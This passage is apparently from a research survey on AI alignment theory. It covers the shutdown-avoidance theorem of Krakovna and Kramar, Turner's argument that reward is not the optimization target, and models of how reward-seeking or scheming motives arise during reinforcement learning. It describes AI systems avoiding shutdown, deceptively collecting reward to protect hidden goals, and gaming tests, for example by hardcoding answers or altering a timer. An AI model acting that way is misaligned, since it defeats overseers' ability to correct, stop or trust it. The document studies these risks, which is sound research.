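After training, the agent reaches a state it has never visited. One action there leads to shutdown, which gives its reward once and ends the episode. The other actions lead to states the agent has also never visited, and it cannot reach any training state from the new state. All rewards are zero or positive.

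Krakovna and Kramar begin the proof by rearranging the rewards of the unvisited states. They argue that this cannot affect the rewards the agent received in training, so the rearranged goal still belongs to the set.

They then take a goal that favours shutdown and swap its shutdown reward, a, with the reward, b, of a recurrent state, which the agent can keep returning to. Let V be the expected number of visits to the recurrent state, with later visits counting for less, and suppose that V is greater than 1. Since shutdown was best before the swap, a is at least Vb and therefore greater than b (unless both are zero, in which case the swap changes nothing). After the swap, shutdown is worth b and the recurrent state is worth Va, which is greater than a, so the agent should now avoid shutdown.

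If n recurrent states have V above 1, each goal that favours shutdown leads to n goals that favour avoiding it. These n goals are different because each has the large reward a in a different place. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown.

For an example with n = 3, suppose the agent can shut down or enter room A, B or C and stay there forever. With γ = 0.9, staying in a room is worth 10 times its reward per step. The next table shows a goal that favours shutdown and the result of applying each of the three swaps to it.

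| Goal | Shutdown reward | Reward in A, B, C | Value of shutdown | Value of the best room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 3, 2, 1 | 100 | 30 |
| Swap with A | 3 | 100, 2, 1 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Swap with B | 2 | 3, 100, 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Swap with C | 1 | 3, 2, 100 | 1 | 1,000 |

These four rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, each of which is a different goal. Shutdown is best only in the 6 that give it the reward of 100, so three quarters of the goals avoid it. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, all 24 goals avoid shutdown, because even a shutdown reward of 4 is less than a room worth 30.

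The discount factor determines which states count towards n. With γ = 0.9, a room where the agent can stay has V above 1 if it is at most 22 steps away. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. A more patient agent can therefore have a much larger n.

### Testing the premises on a half-trained network

The theorem and the prediction that Krakovna and Kramar draw from it rest on four premises:

| Premise | Assumption it uses |
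|---|---|
| Training produces an optimal policy on the training data | Training-optimality |
| In the new state, the agent takes the action that is best for its goal | Goal-optimality |
| Every goal in the set is equally likely | Uniform draw of goals |
| Rearranging the rewards of unvisited states keeps a goal in the set | None of these, but those rewards must not affect which training action is best |

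Training-optimality ensures that the set includes the designers' reward function. A half-trained network's mistakes can exclude that function and other simple goals, but the set would still include goals that give no reward in any training state and arbitrary rewards elsewhere. Rearranging these rewards gives the same bound of n/(n + 1). The bound is also the same if the set allows training actions that are within ε of the best. Relaxing training-optimality therefore doesn't change the conclusion. But the bound doesn't show what training did, because it would be the same for an untrained network.

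Goal-optimality matters more, because a policy that is optimal on the training data could do anything in a state outside those data. The proof therefore also requires the agent to act optimally for its goal in the new state. Random errors are not a serious problem, since the bound also holds for a Boltzmann-rational agent. If such an agent is more likely to shut down than to do anything else, shutdown must have the highest value, and each swap then gives another action a higher value than shutdown.

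The argument fails if the network's behaviour in the new state does not depend on its goal. Changing the training reward in states that training never visits would produce the same updates and therefore the same network. The swap can change behaviour only if the network has a goal that covers those states and acts on it there. The CoinRun agent that stood still in front of monsters might also stand still beside an off switch, whatever its goal. A network with a habit of dodging obstacles might avoid the switch for reasons unrelated to the value of staying on. Without goal-optimality, the theorem implies nothing about either case, which weakens its worrying conclusion.

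Training does not draw goals uniformly either, because networks tend to learn some solutions before others. The bound can absorb a limited bias. If a goal that favours shutdown is at most w times as likely as each of its swapped versions, the probability of avoiding shutdown is at least

n/(n + w)

With n = 3 and w = 27, this guarantees only 10%. Even a large n may offer little protection. With a million recurrent states, w would have to reach a million to reduce the bound to one half, but a difference of 20 bits in description length is enough for that if each extra bit halves a goal's probability. Avoidance could also be more likely than the theorem implies if training favours goals that the agent can achieve only while it is running.

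The remaining premise can fail even for an optimal agent. Suppose the agent could have entered room A during training but never did. A goal with a reward of 100 in that room would have made entering it the best action, so the goal does not fit the training behaviour. Without that swap, the guaranteed share in the example falls from three quarters to two thirds.

### Turner's later view and the remaining case for the theorems

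Alex Turner, the lead author of the first two papers, became one of the strongest critics of how people use these results. In a public exchange with Victoria Krakovna about the shutdown theorem, Turner regretted the thousands of hours spent on power-seeking theory and admitted to sometimes imagining retracting one or both papers. Turner argued that treating reward functions as goals makes readers worse at reasoning about trained networks. The 2022 paper already contains a footnote warning that a trained agent need not optimise reward. Turner views that paper more favourably than the first because it identifies retargetability as the mechanism and has some chance of applying to realistic agents.

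Turner's main objection to the shutdown theorem was that its assumptions predict behaviour badly. In one experiment, a network trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. Turner predicted that the network would tend to go to that area and look for cheese once there, and it did. Almost none of the goals that fit the training would produce this behaviour, since they can assign any rewards to new mazes. If the network's goal were drawn uniformly from that set, the observed behaviour would be very unlikely.

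Krakovna replied that the set was not meant to predict behaviour in general. A modeller who cannot tell which goal an agent has may still predict that it will avoid shutdown, if nearly all the candidate goals favour doing so. Turner agreed that this follows from the assumptions but still thought them unlikely. He also preferred an informal account that predicts correctly to a formal one that does not, while Krakovna argued that errors are easier to find in formal claims.

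Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting rearranged goals at all. An agent that values shutdown above everything else will shut down, however many rearrangements of its values would lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad compares this to a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearranged values that favour crime, but it does not make a decent person more likely to commit a crime. The same objection applies to drawing goals uniformly from the training-compatible set, since training leaves the proportions in the shutdown theorem unchanged.

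Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. Suppose the agent can settle in any of 300 states, of which 297 are in Dreamland and three are ordinary rooms. If every state has a different reward, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 99% of the ways of assigning the rewards to states, so a patient agent should usually go there. Defenders of the theorems could accept this, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could reply that a real agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad finds that reply reasonable but points out that defenders who make it give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

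These objections do not refute the more modest claim that a goal an agent can achieve only by continuing to operate is enough to make it avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) similarly concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But Tarsney adds that this may not predict much, since an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. Thorstad also notes that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, which Turner and colleagues connect to their results only by conjecture.

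Turner has since described another way training could produce power-seeking. Many useful tasks require an agent to gain resources or control, so training on them will reinforce actions that gain resources or control. This training may strengthen a motive to use power for the assigned task or a motive to gain power for its own sake, because both lead to the same rewarded actions. The argument does not depend on optimal policies or a random draw of goals, so it could apply to a half-trained network. But it includes no estimate of how often the second motive would develop.

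## The argument that reward is not the optimization target

Turner's doubts about treating reward functions as goals go back to the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues there that reward is not by definition what a trained agent wants, and that a reward function supplies updates to a network but does not measure how good outcomes are. Many people infer that a capable trained agent will want reward, since a standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to maximize a numerical reward signal. Turner instead predicts that agents trained by policy gradient will not come to pursue reward as their main goal. In a note added in 2023, Turner explained that the essay addresses "model-free" methods, which adjust a policy without learning a model of the environment to plan with, but Turner still thinks the lesson applies more widely.

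### What counts as pursuing reward

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, a cleaning robot might receive reward when a person presses a button, which the person does whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. The robot is a reward optimizer if it would leave the trash where it is and press the button itself, but not if it would keep binning trash after someone disconnected the button. The definition depends only on such choices, so a reward optimizer need not explicitly represent reward.

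While the button is out of reach, both robots bin the trash and earn the same return, so training cannot distinguish between them.

Many textbook sentences about maximizing reward are still correct if read as descriptions of what the training method is for. Daniel Filan defended several that Turner had criticized, including the statement that the agent's job is to find a policy that maximizes long-run reinforcement. Richard Ngo suggested distinguishing the algorithm's optimization target from the policy's. The algorithm's target is reward, and training-optimality concerns how closely training approaches it. The policy's target is whatever the finished system pursues, and the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't require the two targets to be the same.

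### What one update changes

Suppose the robot can bin the trash for a reward of 1, wander about for nothing, or press the button itself for a reward of 10. It has a softmax policy with one adjustable parameter θ_a for each action a. After the robot acts and receives a reward r, a policy gradient update changes each parameter by

Δθ_a = η(r − b)(I_a − π(a))

Here η is the step size, b is the reward the critic predicted, and π(a) is the current probability of action a. I_a is 1 for the action the robot took and 0 for the others. The next table gives the probabilities before and after one update, with η = 1 and b = 0.6.

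| Action | Reward | Before | After binning the trash | After pressing the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin the trash | 1 | 60% | 67.4% | 0.02% |
| Wander | 0 | 39.9% | 32.5% | 0.08% |
| Press the button | 10 | 0.1% | 0.096% | 99.9% |

When the robot bins the trash, the update makes it slightly less likely to press the button. The button's reward of 10 does not affect this update, and the reward of 1 for binning the trash affects only the update's direction and size. Nothing in the update gives the robot a concept of reward or a preference for more of it.

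A real network uses the same weights in many situations, so an update in one situation also changes its behaviour in others. How it changes depends on how the network produced the rewarded action. Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The reward in the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "these friends are fun". If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same reward would have strengthened that thought and moved the person a little towards pursuing reward for its own sake.

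The essay originally described reward as strengthening whatever computations came before it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that this made it hard to explain how the language model GPT-3 learned to use the meanings of words, which an untrained network does not compute. In November 2022, Turner revised the essay to allow for updates that create new computations. The revision leaves open the possibility that a network could develop reward-directed reasoning even if it began without it.

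Turner concludes from the mechanism that a reward function is not a statement of value. Designers often reward intermediate steps, as in potential shaping, to help the agent learn, even if nobody values those steps. Chris van Merwijk, another alignment researcher, accepts the mechanism but thinks the conclusion is only about terminology, because the updates and the resulting network are the same whether or not people call the reward function an objective.

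### Convergence and exploration

Convergence theorems seem to imply that training ends in reward pursuit, because the policy with the highest possible return presses the button. If training covered every situation and reached the optimum, the robot would be a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, which depends only on the robot's choices.

Turner replies that the theorems require exploration that no real agent performs. The essay's example is value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states leading to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, it would eventually raise the value of the states leading to it from the agent's present position, and the agent would go and take it. People's brains do not force them into addiction this way, because people do not try everything. An AI system that tried every action at least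 once would quickly destroy itself, so developers will not build general agents that explore like that.

The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues assumes the conditions Turner has in mind, since it requires training to start in every state and the gradient to be exact. An exact gradient averages over all the actions the robot might take, including the button press. In the example, the exact gradient would raise the button's parameter by about 0.009, whereas the update from one episode of binning trash lowers it slightly. A batch of 32 episodes would include a button press only about 3% of the time.

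At odds of one in a thousand, the robot would still probably press the button at some point in a long run. But tampering usually takes more than one action. If it took ten particular steps, each with a probability of 1%, the robot would complete the sequence by chance about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Turner makes a similar point about situations that training does reach. For example, DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar would not find a large bonus that required 300 precise actions in a row.

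Relaxing training-optimality therefore weakens the worrying conclusion, but only for rewards that the system never encounters in training. A single accidental press can be enough to restore the conclusion, as the last column of the table shows. Turner advises keeping the button away from the system until the system can predict what pressing it would do. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, adding distinguishing situations taught the intended goal because the reward in them was correct. A situation in which the robot can reach the button teaches an unintended goal instead, because the reward there is wrong.

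A sophisticated agent might also avoid such situations deliberately. Turner imagines an agent that has learned to want raspberries, which gave a reward of 1, and knows that a maze contains a blueberry worth 100. It can predict that eating the blueberry would make it want blueberries and so get fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. Jacob Cannell finds this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can predict the update can also predict the reward. Cannell would bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would go for the blueberry. Another commenter defends the possibility, arguing that planning agents also act on learned values, which need not match the reward they predict. Neither side cites an experiment on an agent that understands its own training.

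### Whether training would select reward pursuit

Christiano mainly objects to the prediction that policy gradients will not produce systems that pursue reward. Once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so Christiano expects gradient descent to select policies that do this over time. Reward and task completion differ slightly even in ordinary training, unless designers take extraordinary care to prevent it, so the argument does not require a hidden button. Lukas Finnveden gives the example of a model trained on human feedback, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the rater will reward most.

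How much this matters depends on g, the average extra reward per episode that reward-directed reasoning earns. If a policy can earn an extra 0.5 from raters' mistakes in one episode out of ten, then g = 0.05. An exactly training-optimal policy must collect that extra reward, but an ε-optimal policy can ignore it whenever ε is at least 0.05. Relaxing training-optimality therefore weakens Christiano's conclusion mainly when raters seldom err.

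The kind of reasoning a model learns also depends on when training stops. Suppose a model begins each episode with either task-directed or reward-directed reasoning, starts with a 1% chance of reward-directed reasoning, and trains by the exact softmax policy gradient. This is the same two-action problem as before, where g is how much more reward the reward-directed reasoning earns. The model reaches even odds at t ≈ 1,080 if g = 0.05, and takes ten times as long if g = 0.005. If training stops well before the odds are even, the model still mostly uses task-directed reasoning.

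This calculation assumes that only reward-directed reasoning can collect the extra reward. A model might learn a habit of flattering raters without considering what they will reward. If such habits earn as much as reward-directed reasoning, g is zero and training does not favour that reasoning.

Ngo replied to Christiano that incomplete exploration may give agents other goals before training converges, and asked why optimal policies should be the most important case. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, describes how this could happen. In the first rewarded episodes, the agent gets reward when it completes the task, so it may come to want task completion, reward or both. If it mostly wants to complete the task and later understands its situation, it may avoid cases in which one occurs without the other. Byrnes also notes that regularization can favour one policy over another that earns slightly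 more reward. The two-feature model of early learning supports part of this account, because its first solution lasted through most of a run. But the solution's weight on the proxy kept shrinking as long as the features sometimes differed, and a positive g would push the agent towards reward pursuit in the same steady way.

Turner replies that the selection argument would also imply that humans aim primarily at passing on their genes, because evolution selected for that, and they do not. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot earns reward only when it reaches the only red object, training favours seeking red things just as much as seeking reward.

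Christiano considers the human analogy weak because human brains appear to do much besides reinforcement learning, and because people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, which further selection would strengthen. The evolutionary example does show that selection for a quantity need not produce a system that pursues it, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The point about red objects holds only if reward and its correlate always occur together in training, and Christiano denies that they do.

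Wei Dai proposed a way that reward-directed reasoning could begin. Suppose the network receives its reward as an input. A curious agent notices that this number depends on its behaviour and considers whether increasing it would be good. Even if it answers "bad", a small change to the weights that switched the answer to "good" would raise the expected reward, which gives training a direction to move in. Quintin Pope replied that a policy gradient does not look ahead in this way, because if the agent never answers "good", there is no episode in which that answer led to reward. Oliver Sourbut agreed that training cannot reinforce an untried action, except by generalization from others, but pointed out that much of the purpose of reinforcement learning algorithms is to explore enough. Turner added that a network already getting the reward by simpler means might have little gradient left to build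 anything new, as in gradient starvation.

### Whether the point was new

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already distinguished the "base objective" that training optimizes from the "mesa-objective" that a trained network may pursue. Hubinger accepts Turner's point but objects that it was not new. He says the paper was extremely explicit that nobody knows how to obtain an agent that optimizes a specified reward function, and that most serious alignment researchers already understood this. Van Merwijk adds that the paper's account of deception makes sense only if one thinks of training as reinforcing existing computations.

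Turner answers that calling reward a "base objective" encourages the confusion at issue, and that researchers who know the distinction still forget it. He reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, argued in a workshop talk that trained policies will by default maximize reward outside the situations they were trained in. Turner gave earlier writers more credit after rereading a 2019 post by Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the *Learned Optimization* paper.

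The two accounts can lead to different predictions about the same agent. Turner's raspberry-lover avoids blueberries so that training will not change what it wants. In the scenario that Hubinger and colleagues describe, now called deceptive alignment, it would deliberately collect blueberries so that there was nothing for training to correct. Byrnes attributes the difference to the learning algorithm. Earning a high reward protects a policy's existing goal if training updates the whole policy after each episode, but if training adjusts the agent's values as it acts, eating blueberries teaches it to like them. By this reasoning, the policy gradient methods in Turner's essay fit the deceptive scenario better. A deceptive agent would look like a reward optimizer throughout training while wanting something else.

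### Planning and learned inner algorithms

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that the essay covers only model-free methods. Humans plan with models of the world, and language models learn to imitate them, so Gwern regards the essay as a claim about a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. Turner concedes that reward is the optimization target in the extreme case of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that searches directly for the plan with the most reward.

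Turner and Gwern disagree about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. Turner argues that AlphaZero does not directly optimize reward, because most of its play depends on the network's learned evaluations. Gwern replies that a long enough search would correct every error in those evaluations, so the network only saves computation. Gwern's description fits a complete search, but searching 60 moves with 30 options each would cover more than 10⁸⁸ sequences, and no program comes near that. With a realistic amount of search, AlphaZero's moves still depend on what its network learned to value, as Turner says. The claim that it pursues the reward of winning is therefore exactly true only at an optimum it cannot reach.

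Gwern's other objection is that a model-free method can train a network that itself learns to pursue reward. Suppose a slot machine has two arms, and the left one pays out more often. A simple network with no inputs, trained by policy gradient, learns to pull the left arm. If someone swaps the arms, it keeps pulling the left one, and further training corrects it only slowly. A recurrent network has memory and receives the history of rewards as input. After the same kind of training, it responds to a swap by changing arms after a few losses, even though its weights no longer change.

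This network has learned to approximate the best policy for changing arms. Suppose the better arm pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and there is a 1% chance that someone has just swapped them. A failure on the arm that was better is three times as likely if the arms have been swapped, so each failure triples the odds of a swap, which start at 1 to 99. Ignoring any later swaps, the odds are 81 to 99 after four failures in a row and 243 to 99 after five, so the best policy is to change arms after the fifth. The training method contains no model of the slot machine, but the network acts as if it had one and used it to get more reward.

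The example shows that one cannot conclude that a trained system does not pursue reward just because its training method was model-free. Gwern points out that the reverse inference also fails, since designers can distil the results of planning into a simple habit, such as changing arms after five losses. But the recurrent network is not clearly a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because getting payouts was its whole task, so the task and the reward never conflicted.

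### Turner's second essay

When language models began to cheat on programming tests, people asked Turner whether this refuted the essay, and Turner answered in a second essay. *Reward Functions*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, dates the first essay to 25 July 2022 and the second to 19 December 2025.

Turner blames the confusion on the term "reward hacking", which Dario Amodei and colleagues had used since 2016 for two different behaviours. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. It might overwrite the reward function to always return the largest possible number, or search for the input that its reward model scores highest. In specification gaming, a system scores well in an unintended way, such as by hardcoding the answers to tests. Turner classifies almost all reward hacking observed by 2025 as specification gaming, which the first essay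 did not address.

A model that hardcodes answers may have the goal of getting reward, but its goal may also be to make the tests pass, or it may have a habit of taking shortcuts that training reinforced. Its written reasoning does not establish which explanation is correct. According to Turner, a remark about getting a higher reward could be a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of texts about AI. It could also express a plan to use reward for some other end, or a final goal of getting reward.

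Some cases are hard to classify. One commenter described a model that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead altered the timer to report zero. Byrnes would call this specification gaming because he counts the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, though he accepts that borderline cases probably exist. Another commenter doubted that the distinction matters much, since the two kinds of system would behave differently only in the rare situations where they could change the reward directly.

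Azarbal (2026) notes in *Confusion around the term reward hacking* that many works use the term for undesired behaviour that scores highly under the reward function a model was trained on. Under that definition, nobody can identify reward hacking from a model's behaviour alone, because a shortcut counts only if the training reward favoured it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that had learned many such shortcuts but only a weak drive to use them.

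Turner withdrew one of the arguments he made in 2022. He had argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if reward-directed thoughts were reinforced early in training, and that agents would not yet know about reward that early. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. Turner had been picturing a robot that learns from scratch. A language model's pre-training text already includes discussion of reward and reward optimization, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-directed thoughts from the start.

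In the two-action problem with g = 0.05, a model that starts with a 1% chance of reward-directed reasoning reaches 50% at t ≈ 1,080. If the chance starts at one in a million, reaching 50% takes until t ≈ 10 million. A training run of realistic length might therefore produce reward pursuit in the first case, while early stopping would almost certainly prevent it when the chance starts at one in a million.

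Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, partly for this reason. Models may also learn the stereotype that smart AI systems always seek reward and then behave that way, and developers could probably instil the goal on purpose fairly easily. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. To support this, the essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

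According to the essay, a credible published result would refute this prediction if it showed a system choosing reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, in a range of contexts. The preference would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it, and the system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. A second prediction concerns whether training dynamics alone could cause this behavior. Refuting it would also require that the result hold for a model never trained on text about AI, that it survive the removal of stereotypes about misbehaving AI, or that a credible analysis rule out imitation.

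The condition about influencing the signal makes the prediction narrower than the 2022 definition. A model that ignored a user's request because it expected a grader to reward something else would choose reward over the task without tampering. Turner acknowledges having no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering. OpenAI has since measured reward-seeking by how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers, which covers such cases.

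### Which formal results depend on wanting reward

Turner's argument undermines any formal model that represents a system trained on a reward function R as an agent that maximizes R in every situation. Such a model assumes training-optimality, goal-optimality and that the learned goal is R. A proof that a trained system will take control of its own reward signal typically needs all three assumptions. Relaxing these assumptions weakens that conclusion unless the proof also shows that training included successful tampering with the reward signal, that reward-directed reasoning was present and received more reward than the alternatives, or that the system plans directly for reward.

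Results about returns do not depend on the system's goals. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. This definition compares policies by their returns, so it applies even to a policy made entirely of habits. The program that flatters its users under the rewards of Karwowski and colleagues loses true return whether or not a high score is its goal. Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concerns only the returns a policy earns in training and deployment. To apply these results to a real system, one needs to know how far training raised the return, which Turner does not dispute.

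The argument also leaves Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goal set intact, because a goal only has to fit the agent's behaviour in training to belong to the set. Turner's example of the red object shows that many goals fit and that the reward function R has no special status among them. Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem further assumes that the agent has one of these goals and acts on it in new states. That goal need not be R, so showing that agents do not want reward would not refute the theorem.

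If training a system on a reward R does not imply that the system wants R, then specifying the reward correctly also does not guarantee that the system will want the right thing in every situation. The CoinRun agent is an example of this failure.

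## Evidence on whether more reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking

A system is reward-seeking if it chooses actions because it expects the process that scores its outputs to reward them, even when doing so would harm the intended task. Christiano expects training to select for reward-seeking eventually, while Turner predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. A motive that would dominate if training reached the optimum can still be rare when training stops, so it matters how motives change during training.

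### Motives that fit equally well

In 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out the behavioral selection model, which predicts a trained system's motives from what those motives lead it to do in training. The model describes a system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect its actions. A pattern has influence to the extent that the system would act differently without it. A motive is a pattern that favours the actions it predicts will bring about a certain result.

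Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. A simplified causal graph for this agent is:

cognitive pattern → actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after training

The last arrow is there because reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that produced rewarded actions. One can judge a pattern's fitness by working out which actions it would choose, then following the arrows to see how much those actions add to its own later influence.

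Mallen and Shlegeris find three families of motives that do as well as possible on this graph. A fitness-seeker aims at its own influence after training, or at a close cause of that influence, such as reward. A schemer pursues a goal that later influence would help it achieve, such as long-term power, and seeks reward as a means to that goal. A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and satisfying the reward model, that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour. All three behave alike in training but may behave very differently afterwards. The motives that designers intend usually do slightly worse if the reward is flawed. For example, a model that programs honestly loses reward whenever a test is wrong.

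Even if a model were exactly optimal for its training, which of these families it belonged to would therefore depend on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which include inductive bias and the effects of pre-training. They also don't expect dangerously capable systems to be maximally fit. Many current models probably finish training without trying some exploits that would have been rewarded.

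One of the priors they discuss is based on counting goals. There are many possible long-term goals, and any of them would make a model a schemer, so schemers might be more likely than fitness-seekers. A commenter objected that counting is not a valid argument without an account of which goals networks tend to learn. The objection is sound. If there were 1,000 possible long-term goals and each was a million times less likely than reward-seeking, schemers as a group would be 1,000 times less likely than reward-seekers. The same objection applies to the uniform draw of goals in the shutdown theorem.

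Mallen later wrote that the model leaves out how AI systems might change their motives by reflecting on them, and that such reflection could be the main influence. Motives may also change during deployment, once systems share memories and learn from one another. According to the original account, the graph is of little use if each update depends heavily on the patterns left by earlier updates.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes three similar goals that a system could seek: reward on the whole episode, the return that follows each action, and deployment. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, so the return after every action equals the episode's reward. A system that seeks either one therefore acts the same way, and more training on such tasks cannot distinguish between them.

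Developers could try an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a system high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants reward on the episode should accept if it believes the offer. One that wants to be deployed should refuse, because accepting could prevent its deployment. But if developers keep discarding the systems that accept, they may select for a desire to be deployed, which is harder to detect.

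### How a head start grows

When two motives earn the same reward, more training can still favour one of them. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* demonstrates this with the exact softmax policy gradient, under which the parameter for each motive changes at the rate

probability of the motive × (its reward − the average reward)

When two motives earn equal reward, the likelier one gets the larger update. The ratio of its probability to the other's keeps growing as long as some alternative that earns less reward remains.

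Suppose a helpful motive initially controls 2% of episodes, a reward-seeking motive controls 1%, and a habit that earns nothing controls the rest. Each motive always earns a reward of 1. When half of the episodes succeed, the helpful motive is 6 times as common as the reward-seeking one, and when 99% succeed, it is 50 times as common. If the two starting shares were swapped, the reward-seeking motive would gain the same lead, and the training curve would be identical. In this example, training to the optimum amplifies the initial bias. When updates come from small batches of episodes, chance in the first few batches can also determine which motive dominates.

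Geodesic also considers a case with unequal rewards, in which honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and an exploit always works. If the exploit is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to make honest attempts, then switches to the exploit with enough further training. Stopping training early makes the outcome less worrying in this case, whereas with equal rewards it only reduces the dominant behavior's lead.

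### Task diversity in a toy model

*Physics of RL* (2026) asks when reward-focused reasoning should take over if it starts out rare but useful. In each environment, meaning each type of task, the expected reward is

J = p·s + (1 − p)·q

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about its reward in an episode, s is its success rate when it does, and q is its success rate when it relies on task-specific skills. Training raises p as long as s is greater than q. It also raises s and q, each in proportion to how often the model uses that approach. If q catches up with s while p is still small, p stops rising. Either success rate can reach 100%, so a model can achieve the best possible return without ever reasoning about reward.

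The model also includes learnability, which is how fast p and each skill change, and transfer, which is how much progress in one environment carries over to the others. If the habit of reasoning about reward transfers well and task skills don't, adding environments makes the habit grow faster while each task skill grows at the same pace as before. The post uses "critical diversity" to mean the number of environments at which reward-focused reasoning takes over. In its simulations, critical diversity was higher when such reasoning was rarer at the start, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

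The post finds this boundary by simulation, but a simplified case has an exact solution and can serve as an illustration. Suppose that reward-focused reasoning always succeeds (s = 1) and transfers fully between N identical environments, that task skills don't transfer at all, and that both are equally learnable. With u and v as the log-odds of p and q, the gradient of the total reward gives

du/dt = N·p(1 − p)(1 − q)

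dv/dt = (1 − p)·q(1 − q)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives du/p = N·dv/q. Since 1/p = 1 + e^(−u), and likewise for q, integrating gives

change in (u − e^(−u)) = N × change in (v − e^(−v))

Suppose p starts at 1%, q starts at 50%, and training stops when q reaches 99%. For p to reach 50%, u − e^(−u) must rise by 102.6, from −103.6 to −1. By the time training stops, v − e^(−v) has risen by 5.585. The ratio is 18.4, so p reaches 50% before training stops if there are at least 19 environments. With 10 environments, p rises only to about 2%. The next table gives the number of environments needed for other starting points and stopping times.

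| Starting value of p | Stop at q = 90% | Stop at q = 99% | Stop at q = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 34 | 19 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 326 | 180 | 128 |

Making reward-focused reasoning ten times rarer at the start raises the required diversity of environments roughly tenfold, while longer training lowers it. Endless training would produce reward-seeking at any level of diversity, because reward-focused reasoning keeps a slight advantage as long as q is below 100%. But with a single environment and a start at 1%, p would reach 50% only after the failure rate of the task skill had fallen to about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a real run with few environments would show almost no reward-seeking. Relaxing the assumption of training-optimality therefore weakens the worrying conclusion much more when training is narrow than when it is diverse.

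The prediction about diversity requires that reward-focused reasoning helps on average and transfers at least as well as task skills do. The toy model also treats the two skills as unrelated, although a network that can guess what a grader will reward often still needs the task skill to produce it. One commenter pointed out that the toy model doesn't account for how much training each skill takes, which could favor either one.

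### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An aligned model and a reward-seeking model act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes them by changing what models believe about the grader. The researchers continued training each model on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if a claim about the grader's preference were true. They didn't just state the preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve it or treat it as a test.

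One version of the documents says that OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model trains on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show a model acting on it, so the model cannot just imitate an example. About 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, describe each party's preference.

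The grader and the users need opposing preferences to rule out an effect that the researchers call belief transfer. When documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that other parties shared it. A model might then write list comprehensions to please users, because it inferred from the grader's preference that users liked them too.

The measure compares the two copies. If R is the share of a copy's answers that use some feature f, such as list comprehensions, the gap is

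logit R(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − logit R(other party wants f, grader doesn't)

where logit means log-odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership, and against a fictional EU law that served as a control. They measured three matters of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or failing at once.

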